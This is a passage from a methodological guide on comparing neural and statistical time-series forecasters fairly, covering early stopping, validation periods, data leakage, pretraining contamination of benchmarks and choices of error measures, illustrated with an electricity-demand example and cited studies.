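Direct evidence on this choice for forecasting is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues stopped every network on validation MASE but trained each one on the loss its developers intended, so some used squared errors, some absolute errors and some quantile losses. They did not repeat the runs with another stopping measure, so their results do not show whether MASE was a good choice. *Which Past Matters?* (2026), a study of transformers that forecast share returns, instead uses the same combined loss for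 training and stopping.

The analyst can decide when to stop training separately from which checkpoint to keep. If there is enough time, the analyst can train each network for the maximum number of steps and then keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation MASE. Otherwise, the analyst can set a generous patience and stop a run when the loss function used for training no longer improves on the validation period, but still choose the checkpoint by validation MASE.

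The choice also affects the comparison with statistical models. ARIMA software usually fits the coefficients to keep one-step errors small, whatever measure the comparison reports. Stopping a transformer's training based on the MASE of 24-hour forecasts therefore tunes it to the reported measure and horizon in a way that ARIMA is not. For the best-use question, this is partly a legitimate advantage of the network, but the analyst should also use validation MASE to choose among the 24 ARIMA candidates described earlier.

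### Validation data that only the network gives up

Early stopping requires data that the network does not train on, which in forecasting is normally the most recent data before the test period. ETS and ARIMA need no validation period, so they can use every observation up to the forecast date.

In the electricity example, ARIMA can learn from 584 days before the test begins, while the transformer learns from 511, an eighth fewer. The transformer's newest training example is 73 days old on the first test day. If a district's daily pattern changed during those 73 days, ARIMA's coefficients can reflect the change, unlike the transformer's weights.

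Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026), in *CLOUDADV*, used this arrangement to forecast the processor and memory use of seven virtual machines. They split 196 days of data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test periods. They fitted the statistical models on the training and validation periods together, so that the models' state would line up with the start of the test. For TSMixer, a network made of perceptrons, they used the validation period for early stopping and model selection, so they trained it on about 118 days, without the roughly 39 days just before the test.

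The results do not reveal how much this cost TSMixer, because ARIMA had a different handicap. Bell and colleagues fitted it only to the latest 200 values, which are about four days of half-hourly data. The MASE scores were:

| Forecast | ARIMA, processor use | TSMixer, processor use | ARIMA, memory | TSMixer, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, half-hourly data | 1.84 | 1.26 | 5.07 | 13.00 |
| Week, 6-hourly data | 1.07 | 0.71 | 3.62 | 3.79 |
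| Month, 12-hourly data | 0.84 | 0.56 | 3.46 | 2.67 |

TSMixer forecast processor use better than ARIMA at every horizon, despite its older training data. ARIMA was far better at forecasting memory use over a day. Current data might be particularly valuable there, but the test also moved the forecast origin by one step for ARIMA and by a full horizon for TSMixer. Measuring the effect of the missing 39 days would require training TSMixer both with and without them.

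#### Doing without early stopping

Training for a fixed number of epochs would avoid the need for a validation period to decide when to stop. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026), which compares models that predict when medical events will happen, turns early stopping off by default to keep the comparison fair. In its test on one dataset, training two networks for a fixed 300 epochs gave better predictions than early stopping on most measures, although one network scored slightly higher on one measure with early stopping.

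That result comes from a single dataset outside forecasting, and 300 epochs may have suited that dataset. The M4 experiments by Sprangers and colleagues showed that a fixed number of epochs can suit other data badly. Researchers usually need the validation period for other decisions about a network too. For example, *Learning What to Share* (Khoury, Omari and Schuster, 2026) uses it to choose the settings, the checkpoint and the strength of a correction its method adds to the forecasts. Removing early stopping there would not have freed the validation data for training.

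### Retraining on both periods

The most common remedy is to use the validation period first for stopping and then for training. The analyst notes how many steps the network took to reach its best checkpoint, then retrains it from scratch on the training and validation periods together for the same number of steps. This is not leakage, because it uses no test data. Prechelt recommended it for real applications but did not use it in the 1,296 experimental runs.

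*Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), which forecasts disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, follows this procedure. It uses the last 20% of the training interval for tuning and early stopping, then trains the final models on the whole interval. In HopFormer, the trees and the small network that make the first prediction are also retrained on all of their data after an inner stopping test, but the main networks and the ten competitors are not.

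The analyst has to decide whether to carry over the number of steps or the number of epochs. In the electricity example, adding the validation period lengthens an epoch from about 13,950 steps to about 16,000. If the best checkpoint came after four epochs, or 55,800 steps, the same number of steps covers only about 3.5 epochs of the larger dataset. Four epochs would take 64,000 steps. More data usually allow longer training before overfitting begins, which favors keeping the number of epochs, but keeping the number of steps is more cautious. With 15% more data, the choice should make little difference.

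Rounding to whole epochs can matter more when training is short. *Which Past Matters?* stops after two epochs without improvement, then retrains from the same initial weights for the selected number of epochs. Its 264 final models trained for a median of four epochs, with a range of 1 to 12. At four epochs, a difference of one epoch changes the amount of training by 25%. Checking for improvement several times per epoch would allow a more precise stopping point.

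The main weakness of retraining is that no validation data remain to check the result. A second run from different random weights might need more steps than the first, or might forecast badly, and the analyst would not find out until the test. Starting from the same initial weights removes one source of variation. Training several copies and averaging their forecasts reduces the rest but takes more computing time.

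### Several validation periods

Retraining does not help if the validation period gave a misleading number of steps. Suppose the power company's two years of data begin on 1 January. The validation period runs from 27 May to 7 August of the second year, and the test period from 8 August to the end of December. The analyst would choose the stopping point using early-summer demand and test the network mostly on autumn and winter demand.

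Rolling validation spreads the choice over more of the year. The analyst could train three times, each time validating on the 73 days that follow the training data:

| Run | Training data | Validation period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 365 days | 1 January to 14 March |
| 2 | first 438 days | 15 March to 26 May |
| 3 | first 511 days | 27 May to 7 August |

If the best checkpoints come after 40,000, 52,000 and 46,000 steps, the final run on all 584 days uses the average, 46,000. With runs of up to two hours, the three validation runs and the final run take up to eight hours, compared with up to four for one validation run and one retraining. Doing this for all 24 candidates would take a long time, so the analyst could choose the settings on the third period and use the other two only to set the number of steps.

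In *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction*, Doll, Liesch and colleagues (2026) tested how much the validation scheme matters. They used weekly water levels from 100 wells in the German state of Brandenburg and held back the last 20% of each series for testing. A convolutional network and an LSTM predicted the next week's level from 52 weeks of weather data. Half of the series were stationary, meaning their mean and variance stayed roughly constant.

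The researchers compared three validation schemes on the data before the test period. In the simplest, they validated once, on the last fifth of the data. In the second, they picked five random dates and validated on the stretch after each. In the third, blocked cross-validation, they cut the data into five consecutive blocks and validated on each in turn while training on the other four. Early stopping set the number of epochs in each run, and they averaged these numbers when a scheme had several runs. They then retrained on all the data before the test period. They used ten different random starts throughout.

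The table shows the median gap between the validation error and the test error, both measured as root mean squared errors in metres:

| Scheme | Convolutional network, all wells | LSTM, all wells | Convolutional network, non-stationary | LSTM, non-stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final period | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Five random dates | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Five blocks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

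Validating on a single final period, which Doll and colleagues describe as the most common choice in their field, gave the least reliable estimates. For example, the water level in one well was unusually high throughout that period, from 2010 to 2014, so the LSTM's validation error there differed from its test error by 0.12 metres. The difference was 0.03 metres when the validation error was averaged over five blocks.

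These gaps measure how well each scheme predicted the test error, not which scheme chose the best number of epochs, since a scheme could accurately predict a large error. Still, a validation period that misrepresents the test error is a poor basis for choosing the number of epochs.

The advantage of blocks may also not carry over to the power company, because the transformer's input is past demand, while the groundwater networks received only weather data. If the transformer is validated on an early block, it trains on later demand, which contains some information about how each district developed after that block. Doll and colleagues mention earlier work on models that use a series' own past, in which repeated dates gave better estimates than blocks for non-stationary series. The three-run scheme above is closer to the repeated-dates method, and it never trains on data from after the validation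 period.

### Withholding the data from both sides

The analyst can also remove the asymmetry by fitting ARIMA only to the first 511 days. ARIMA still receives the later observations when it forecasts, but its coefficients stay fixed, like the transformer's weights. This requires no extra training of the network.

Suppose ARIMA has a MASE of 0.79 when fitted to 511 days and 0.76 when fitted to 584, and the transformer has 0.74 and 0.72. The three possible comparisons are:

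| Data used for fitting | ARIMA | Transformer | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA 584 days, transformer 511 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Both 511 days | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Both 584 days | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

In this invented case, the usual practice of withholding the last 73 days of data from only the transformer halves its measured lead over ARIMA, compared with letting both models use all the data. Withholding those days from both models slightly exaggerates the lead, because ARIMA benefits more from them.

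For the architecture question, equal data matter most, so either of the last two rows will do. For the best-use question, the analyst should not withhold data from ARIMA, because a skilled user would include the latest ten weeks. The analyst should instead retrain the transformer on both periods. For the deployment question, the analyst should copy what the company would do. If its staff would train the network once and deploy the early-stopped checkpoint without retraining, the first row is the right comparison, because the missing 73 days are then a disadvantage of choosing a network.

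## Keeping the test period out of the model

Retraining on the validation period doesn't use test data, but test data can influence a model in less obvious ways. This leakage lowers the reported error without improving the forecasts, and it rarely helps every model equally. A global network with hundreds of checkpoints or a pretrained forecaster with a huge training corpus has many more ways to benefit than a local ETS model.

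### What a model may use

For a forecast made at midnight before the 50th test day, the analyst may use demand from the first 49 test days as inputs to the power company's models or to refit them. This is not leakage, even though those values belong to the test period, because the company would have them by then. Using demand from day 50 or later would be leakage, as would choosing the settings for day 50 by comparing errors over all 146 days.

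A simple test catches many mistakes. The analyst picks a forecast origin, overwrites every later value in the raw data with nonsense, and runs the whole program again with the same random seed. If the forecast from that origin changes by more than rounding, later data have influenced it. This overwriting test cannot detect choices that people made after looking at test results, or data that a pretrained forecaster saw earlier. Each route also has its own symptom and check:

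| Route | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Windows cut before the split | shuffled or ten-fold validation gives much lower errors than a test on the latest data | compare dates: every training target must come before the first test origin |
| Scaling or decomposing the whole series | the error hardly grows with the horizon, or forecasts turn before the data do | the overwriting test |
| Inputs that arrive too late | the gains come mostly from unusual days or from figures that later changed | write down when each input became available |
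| Related series with later data | the model anticipates shocks | use one calendar cut-off for all series |
| Choosing by test error | the test error is lower than the validation error | search the code for test scores before the final run |
| Test data in the pretraining corpus | the model's lead is much larger on well-known public data | compare the values themselves, not the datasets' names |

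None of these symptoms is proof. A test period can simply be easier than the validation period, for instance.

### Windows cut before the split

Suppose the analyst cuts the two years of demand into windows of 336 input hours and 24 target hours, one starting every hour, and randomly assigns 80% of them to training and 20% to testing. Almost every test window then has a 96% chance that at least one of its two neighbours, which start an hour earlier or later, is in the training set. That neighbour shares 23 of the test window's 24 target hours, so the network can score well by memorising them. In *Machine learning validation*, a set of training slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Luise, Kuehnert and Dramsch (2026) equate random splits of time series with interpolation, which means filling gaps between known values.

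Keeping the windows in order and training on the first 80% causes much less leakage. Training and test windows then overlap only near the boundary. With one-step forecasts, no test target appears in the training set. The first test windows include the last training values as inputs, as they would in real use.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on an LSTM with one layer of 64 units. Their data were 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017. In the leaky version they cut the windows from the whole series and then split them. In the clean version they split the series first and cut windows within each part. They tried three validation schemes, all of which kept the days in order:

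- The two-way split used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.
- The three-way split used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.
- Ten-fold cross-validation tested on each tenth of the series in turn and trained on the other nine.

The table shows how much lower the root mean squared error was in the leaky version, as a percentage of the clean error:

| Input window | Days ahead | Two-way | Three-way | Ten-fold |
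|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 7 days | 1 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 3 days | 1 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 days | 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 days | 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

The two-way and three-way splits produce changes of at most 5%, as expected. Albelali and Ahmed attribute the one negative value to noise.

The large effects in ten-fold cross-validation are harder to interpret. A fold has about 146 days, and only about ten windows straddle each end of it, which seems too few to lower the error by a fifth. Cutting windows within each part also removes the first ten or so days of a fold from the targets, so the two versions are tested on slightly different days. For forecasts two days ahead, the clean version's error varied widely between runs, with a mean of 2.09 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Both versions also train on days after the test fold,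 so even the clean one is not a realistic forecasting test. The study shows that the order of cutting and splitting can matter, but it used one short series and one small network, so the 20% figure can't be assumed to apply elsewhere.

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, cross-validation works for a pure autoregression if the model captures all the correlation between successive values. The analyst can check this by testing the forecast errors for leftover correlation. But ETS processes a series in order and cannot properly handle a missing block, so ten-fold cross-validation is a poor way to compare it with a neural network.

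### Scaling and decomposition of the whole series

Scaling with the mean and standard deviation of the whole series is a well-known mistake, though often a small one. Suppose a factory opens at the start of the test period and adds 50 megawatt-hours to one district's electricity use every hour. The training mean is 94.3, but the mean of the whole series is 104.3, because the test period makes up a fifth of it. A network that leans towards the average when its input is uninformative now leans towards a value 10 megawatt-hours closer to the truth. However, the mean does not show when the factory opens.

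Smoothing and decomposition can leak far more, because they can carry later values into every input. Take a moving average of three values centred on today. If demand was 100 yesterday, is 100 today and will be 130 tomorrow, the average is 110. A model that receives this average along with the raw values can calculate tomorrow's demand exactly:

$$3 \times 110 - 100 - 100 = 130$$

More elaborate methods have the same property. The empirical wavelet transform, for example, splits a series into frequency bands. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that applying it to a whole series makes each band's value in a given month depend on later months. *VMDNet* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes decomposing the entire series before training as prevalent in studies that use a related method, variational mode decomposition.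 Some researchers split the data first but then decompose whole stretches at once, so early values in a stretch still depend on later ones.

The remedy is to decompose each input window separately, using only values up to the forecast origin. The tourism study applies the same rule when it interpolates monthly figures to a finer time scale. A value halfway between two months depends on the later month, so the study uses only the months up to the origin.

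Decomposition can still be useful under this rule. When Feng and colleagues removed it from their network, the mean squared error of its two-week-ahead forecasts of Polish electricity demand rose by 7.8%. They did not run a leaky version for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much earlier studies gained from leakage. ARIMA's differencing and the smoothing in ETS use only past values, so decomposing the whole series mainly makes networks that use it as an extra step look more accurate than they are.

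### Inputs that arrive too late

Some inputs are accurate but would not have been available in time. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses a summary of the whole current day. It can't be run before midnight, so people who work from nine to five would get the forecast on the day it is meant to predict.

Figures can also change after publication. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) re-examines a result from *Nature* about ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting programs. For the 2024/25 season, ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states scored 11% better than the official ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many research teams. However, ERA used the final, corrected figures, while the ensemble used those available each week.

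Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the most recent figure later changed. ERA and the ensemble were equally good where it changed by at most 1%, but ERA was 31% better where it changed by more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of ERA's lead. Even without the leak, a revised version of ERA ranked first for all three diseases in the study when it forecast the 2025/26 season in real time, before later corrections were available.

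The power company has the same problem if some meter readings arrive late or need correcting. To test its models fairly, it needs a saved copy of the data as they stood at each midnight.

### Related series with later data

A global model can also learn about one series' future from another series. In M3 and M4, the series did not all cover the same dates. If one company's training data ran to 2010 and another's test period was 2009, a global network could have trained on the recovery from a recession before forecasting it, while a local ETS model could not. The power company's districts all have the same cut-off date, so this problem does not arise.

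*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz with passenger numbers in Madrid. The model forecast metro traffic without having trained on it. When its training data on buses, roads and trains ended before the test period, the mean absolute error was 439. When those data extended through the test period, the error was 248, which is 43% lower. This is close to a worst case, because almost all the training series were correlated with metro traffic.

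Meyer and colleagues tested a weaker link between training and test data. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven share indices other than the S&P 500, and had it forecast the S&P 500 during the crash of early 2020. Its mean absolute error until 1 May was 217 points when the index data ended in December 2019 and 190 when they ran to December 2020, although fewer than 1% of the training values were leaked. After 1 May the two versions did equally well.

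The version with later data was better in eight of ten runs. The average difference was 27 points, with a standard error of about 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But all ten runs concern the same crash, and Meyer and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Choosing by test error

An analyst who never trains on test values can still leak information by choosing the settings or checkpoints that do best on the test period. Suppose they run 20 tuning trials of 40 epochs each and save a checkpoint after every epoch, for a total of 800. If they calculate the test error of every checkpoint and report the lowest, that error will be low partly by luck.

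The amount of luck is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Assume that all $n$ checkpoints are equally good and that their test scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score is then expected to be $\sigma E_n$ better than the average, with

$$E_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution.

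| Scores to choose from | 1 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | 0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

If the true MASE is 0.760 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of 800 checkpoints will have a test MASE of about 0.744. In the invented architecture example, the transformer beat the global linear model by 0.02, and luck alone could produce 0.016 of that.

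Real checkpoints give less, because their scores are correlated. All of them forecast the same test days, and two neighbouring checkpoints from one run differ by only one epoch of training. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected lead shrinks to

$$\sigma E_n\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the best of the 800 beats the average by 1.0 standard deviation instead of 3.2, and the reported MASE is 0.755. If the 40 checkpoints within each run were identical but the runs were independent, there would be only 20 different scores, and the best would beat the average by 1.9 standard deviations.

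ETS gains little or nothing when the analyst chooses by test error, because its automatic search never uses test scores. Even if the analyst tries six versions with different histories and seasonal periods, the gain in the table is at most 1.3 standard deviations, and the standard deviation is probably smaller because many of these versions make similar forecasts. So if ETS and a network are equally accurate, choosing by test error makes the network look better. The same applies to picking the best random seed, lookback window or data preparation on the test period.

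Researchers can also choose the test data. Meyer and colleagues cite Roque and colleagues' study of cherry-picking, in which 46% of the models could come first if someone picked the right four datasets. The choice of datasets affected the results of deep learning models more than those of classical methods.

### Benchmark data in the pretraining corpus

A pretrained forecaster may have trained on the same series that a benchmark uses for testing. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasters published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they found, only about 24 (6%) had never appeared in the training data of any of these models. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it to see how well they forecast unfamiliar series. Comparing all four on this dataset would favour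 Lag-Llama and Timer.

Training and test data can overlap even when their dataset names differ. Elecdemand is part of the Australian dataset, divided by 1,000, and another electricity dataset is called both Electricity and ECL. Researchers also disagree about what counts as overlap. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, ask developers to report whether a model trained on any part of a dataset at the same frequency, so training on daily totals of an hourly test series does not count. Meyer and colleagues would count it, because the daily totals contain the same trends and many of the same cycles.

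#### How much overlap changes the error

The largest differences are for a pretrained forecaster called Moirai. The benchmark paper GIFT-Eval compares the original model, which had trained on 0.1% of the benchmark's test data, with a new version trained for the paper without any of those data. Meyer and colleagues averaged the differences in mean absolute percentage error between the two. The original's error was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. By model size, the gap was 4 points for the small model, 13 for the middle one and 34 for the large one.

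These averages are shaky because the table behind them lists the same numbers under two different datasets, which looks like a copying error. The two versions were also trained on different corpora, so they differ in more than the overlap. The original was less accurate at every size on taxi data at the medium horizon.

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect in Chronos. They compared 299 stretches of daily rainfall from its training files with 300 from nearby gauges that are not in those files, all from 2010 to 2014. They scored the forecasts by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what happened. MASE was useless here because about 73% of days were dry and the models' median forecast was usually zero.

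Chronos did slightly worse on rainfall data it had trained on than on data it hadn't, apparently because rainfall at those gauges is harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues concluded that the advantage from having trained on the test data, if any, was below about 5–6%. This limit depends on the adjustment being right, and the study could reliably detect only an advantage of at least 11.5%.

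They also trained six models further on data that included extra copies of some rainfall series. Exact copies had a detectable effect on five of the models after 8 to 80 exposures, but never on the small Moirai. They estimate that Chronos's pretraining included each day of the rainfall records only about once, which would explain why overlap hardly mattered. Near-copies and mixtures of series also affected TimesFM, so related data may be a bigger problem for that model.

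The two studies may not contradict each other. The GIFT-Eval gap was widest for the large Moirai, which Yang and colleagues did not test because they could not train it stably. For now, an overlap is a reason to set a score aside, but it may not explain the model's whole lead.

#### Detecting overlap from outside

Any good model forecasts a smooth seasonal series well, so low error does not prove that a model has seen a dataset. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, test for this by training the model a little further on the dataset. They suspect that the model has already seen it if the error falls unusually fast while the weights hardly move, compared with models that have not seen the data. They calibrated the test on 137 datasets, using the developers' published training lists as the correct answers. According to those lists, TimesFM 2.0 had trained on 9% of the datasets and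 the first Moirai on 96%.

The method's reliance on these lists is a weakness, because auditors need it most where the lists are incomplete. Yang and colleagues tried one of its signals, the movement of the weights, on the rain gauges. The signal responded to the copies they had planted but did not separate familiar gauges from unfamiliar ones.

### Sealed, later, simulated and live data

#### Sealed test data

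The simplest protection is to hide the test outcomes from the people who build the models, as forecasting competitions do. The power company could give the last 146 days to a colleague who scores each model once. This stops the analyst from choosing by test error, but only if each model gets a single score. A competitor who can submit 20 versions and see every result can still pick the one with the lowest test error. Hiding the outcomes also does not help if a pretrained forecaster has already trained on a public copy of the data or on closely related series.

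New datasets have a similar weakness. *It's TIME* (2026) introduces a benchmark of fresh data, but as Shchur and colleagues point out, later models can be trained on the data once they are public.

#### Later data

Meyer and colleagues want every test value to be more recent than the latest training data of any model in the comparison. This keeps both copies of the test data and related series from the same period out of the training data. But the test period has to start later whenever a model with more recent training data is added, which can leave it very short. Models trained on earlier data from the same source may still have an advantage, a possibility that *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* examines.

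Later data are suitable for comparing models with each other, but not for measuring how much one model gained from leakage. In the rainfall study, data from 2024 onwards were easier to forecast than data from the same network of gauges a decade earlier, and the difference was about twice as large as the one between familiar and unfamiliar gauges. Comparing a model's scores on old and new data would therefore mostly have measured how much easier the rain had become to forecast.

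A later test period also doesn't stop people from making choices based on test error. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) tests forecasts of the carbon emissions from Nordic electricity, using hours that fall after the models' release. The outcomes were already available when the researchers made the forecasts, and they state that this is not a live evaluation. They had registered their plan beforehand, which limits the choices they could make afterwards. They also keep a separate log of forecasts issued a few hours after midnight, when most of the 96 target hours are still in the future.

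#### Simulated data

An analyst can generate new artificial series for each test, so no model can have trained on them, and the analyst knows exactly what process produced them. However, the choice of generator can determine which model wins, as with the simulated ARIMA series on which ARIMA beat TimesFM-3. A pretrained forecaster may also have trained on output from a similar generator. Even if the simulation is fair, real demand may behave differently.

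#### Live evaluation

The strictest remedy is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform from Meyer's university, does this with 186 series on electricity demand, generation and prices. In each round, participants receive the latest 1,000 values and must submit their forecasts before the next value appears. The platform scores the forecasts once the whole horizon has passed. It also stores the data as they stood at each moment, so later corrections do not change the record of what a model could have known.

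The platform's creators produced its 2025 results retrospectively, by running the models on past data. Each model entered only from its release date, so the results still count as a test on later data. The pretrained forecaster TiRex had a MASE of 0.682, and the seasonal naive forecast had 0.975. This is weak evidence about neural and statistical models in general, because the only statistical baselines were naive forecasts and simple averages, with no ETS or ARIMA. The models' average MASE scores also cover different months, since TiRex took part from the end of May and Chronos-2 only from mid-October. Comparing their scores directly therefore mixes differences in accuracy with seasonal effects.

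Other live benchmarks cover different data. Impermanent uses activity on the software site GitHub. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) gives each dataset equal weight so that frequently updated ones do not dominate.

Live evaluation is slow because the power company would have to wait almost five months to collect 146 new test days, and would have to start again if it changed a model in the meantime. It could instead use the sealed test to choose a model now, then have both that model and the runner-up forecast every midnight. This would take little extra work, and the company would know by the end of the winter whether the ranking holds.

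## Scoring forecasts and testing the difference

After the test days, the power company has more than a million hourly errors per model and has to base a decision on them. Which model wins can depend on the error measure, how the analyst averages it and which forecasts they leave out. Chance may also explain part of the winner's lead.

### The measure and the target of the forecast

Suppose a factory in one district runs a night shift on 40% of nights, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Demand in a given night hour is 130 megawatt-hours with the shift and 80 without it. Two models have learned these odds perfectly, but one forecasts the median and the other the mean:

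| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (the median) | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 (the mean) | 24 | 600 |

Two models with the same information can each win on a different measure if one forecasts the mean and the other the median. The mean has the lowest expected squared error, and the median has the lowest expected absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly increases the absolute error when the outcome is below it and reduces the error when the outcome is above it, so the best forecast has half of the outcomes on each side.

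A network trained on squared errors learns to forecast the mean, and one trained on absolute errors learns to forecast the median. MASE is an absolute error divided by a constant for each series, so reporting it favours the network trained on absolute errors. It also puts ARIMA and ETS at a disadvantage, because they normally forecast means. This matters a lot for skewed data, but not when the possible outcomes are symmetric, because the mean and median are then the same. If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero, and a useless forecast of zero every day can have the lowest MAE.

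For the best-use question, the analyst should be able to optimize every model for the reported measure. If that is MASE, the analyst can train the transformer on absolute errors and use the median of ARIMA's forecast distribution as its forecast. For the deployment question, the measure should reflect what errors cost the company. Absolute error is the better choice if an error of 20 megawatt-hours costs twice as much as an error of 10, and squared error is better if it costs four times as much.

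The two measures can disagree on real data. *FreqLens* (2026) introduces a neural forecaster that analyses frequencies and compares it with iTransformer on weather data. The new model's mean squared error was 0.093 lower than iTransformer's, but its MAE was only 0.0007 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) use the term "metric monoculture" for the almost total reliance on these two measures in long-horizon forecasting research.

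A company that needs a range as well as a single number has to score the range separately. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, the method with the best point forecasts ranked eleventh of 25 for its prediction intervals. On the M5 retail data, with fewer methods compared, the two rankings mostly agreed.

### Averaging over series and datasets

To combine datasets with different units, researchers often divide each model's error by a baseline's. Suppose a model has half the baseline's error on one dataset and twice its error on another. The relative errors are 0.5 and 2.0, and their arithmetic and geometric means are

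$$\frac{0.5+2.0}{2}=1.25 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{0.5\times 2.0}=1.0$$

If the ratios of a model's errors to the baseline's are 0.5 and 2.0, their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the model seems 25% worse than the baseline. But dividing the baseline's errors by the model's gives ratios of 2.0 and 0.5, which have the same mean, so now the baseline seems 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1.0 both ways, which makes it the better choice for relative errors.

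The weakness of the geometric mean of relative errors is that a tiny error on one easy dataset can dominate it. A relative error of 0.01 on one dataset outweighs doubled errors on six others. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, found a milder form of this on GIFT-Eval. When they compared every pair of its top ten entries by geometric mean, a single dataset, usually one on solar power, accounted for more than half of the estimated variance in 28 of the 45 pairs.

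Averaging ranks limits the influence of any one dataset, but it can produce a different winner. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks. The 2025 version of the study covered five models, plus iPatch, a combination of iTransformer and PatchTST that the researchers built themselves:

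| Model (averages over 14 datasets) | Rank | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPatch | 3.07 | 0.604 | 0.431 |
| TimeXer | 3.43 | 0.712 | 0.470 |
| PatchTST | 3.50 | 0.738 | 0.476 |
| TimeMixer | 3.57 | 2,408 | 2.675 |
| iTransformer | 3.71 | 0.570 | 0.426 |
| DLinear | 3.71 | 0.797 | 0.494 |

iTransformer has the lowest average error but shares the worst average rank. TimeMixer has an absurd squared error but an ordinary rank, because nearly all of its average comes from one dataset, exchange rates.

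A model's average rank depends on which other models take part. Suppose model A beats model B on one dataset and loses to it on another, so both have an average rank of 1.5. A third model then finishes between them on the first dataset and last on the second. A still has an average rank of 1.5, but B now has 2, although neither model has changed. GIFT-Eval sorts its entries by average rank. Over 141 updates, Sikder and Pillutla counted 20 cases in which two of its top ten entries swapped places only because someone had submitted another model.

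Counting wins doesn't show how badly a model does when it loses. Qiu and colleagues tested 21 methods on 3,117 seasonal series. Linear regression had the lowest percentage error on 603 of them, more than any other method, but its average MASE was 7.8 billion. A few exploding forecasts must have produced that average. Reporting the median error, the average and the number of exploded forecasts together would show a model's performance much more clearly than either the wins or the average alone.

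#### Totals or single series

The analyst also has to decide whether to measure errors on each series separately or on their total. Suppose one model's demand forecasts for two districts are 5 megawatt-hours too high and 5 too low, and another's are both 3 too high. The first model has the larger average absolute error, 5 against 3, but its forecast of the combined demand is correct, while the second model's is 6 too high.

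*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* shows how much a method's rank can depend on whether it forecasts a total or individual customers. The paper uses the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers on a marketplace. For the market total, the company's seasonal naive forecast with drift ranked second of 19 methods, and no method was significantly better. For individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. It still fell from second to 17th when the same 19 methods and forecast dates were used at both levels.

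Fluctuations in individual customers' demand largely cancel out in the total, leaving a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. The same happened in the M5 data, where a similar baseline ranked first of seven for the total but last for single products in single shops. If the power company buys electricity for all 300 districts at once, it should score forecasts of the total, but if it manages the local networks separately, it should score forecasts for each district.

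### Failed and missing forecasts

Some methods fail to forecast some series because the fit does not converge, the run exceeds its time limit or the series is too short. If these series are also hard to forecast, leaving them out of a method's average makes that method look better.

Suppose ARIMA fails on 30 of the 300 districts. On the other 270 it has a MASE of 0.74 and the transformer has 0.72. On the 30 difficult districts the transformer has 1.10 and a seasonal naive forecast 1.30. The analyst could report any of these comparisons:

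| Treatment of the 30 districts | ARIMA | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out for ARIMA only | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Leave them out for both | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Use the seasonal naive forecast where ARIMA fails | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The first row is misleading, because ARIMA wins only when its score leaves out the hard districts. The second row compares the fitted models fairly, but only for districts where ARIMA works. The third row is best for the deployment question, since the company needs a forecast for every district and would use a simple one if ARIMA failed. The analyst should choose this substitute forecast before the test, also use it for networks whose training fails, and report how often each method needed it.

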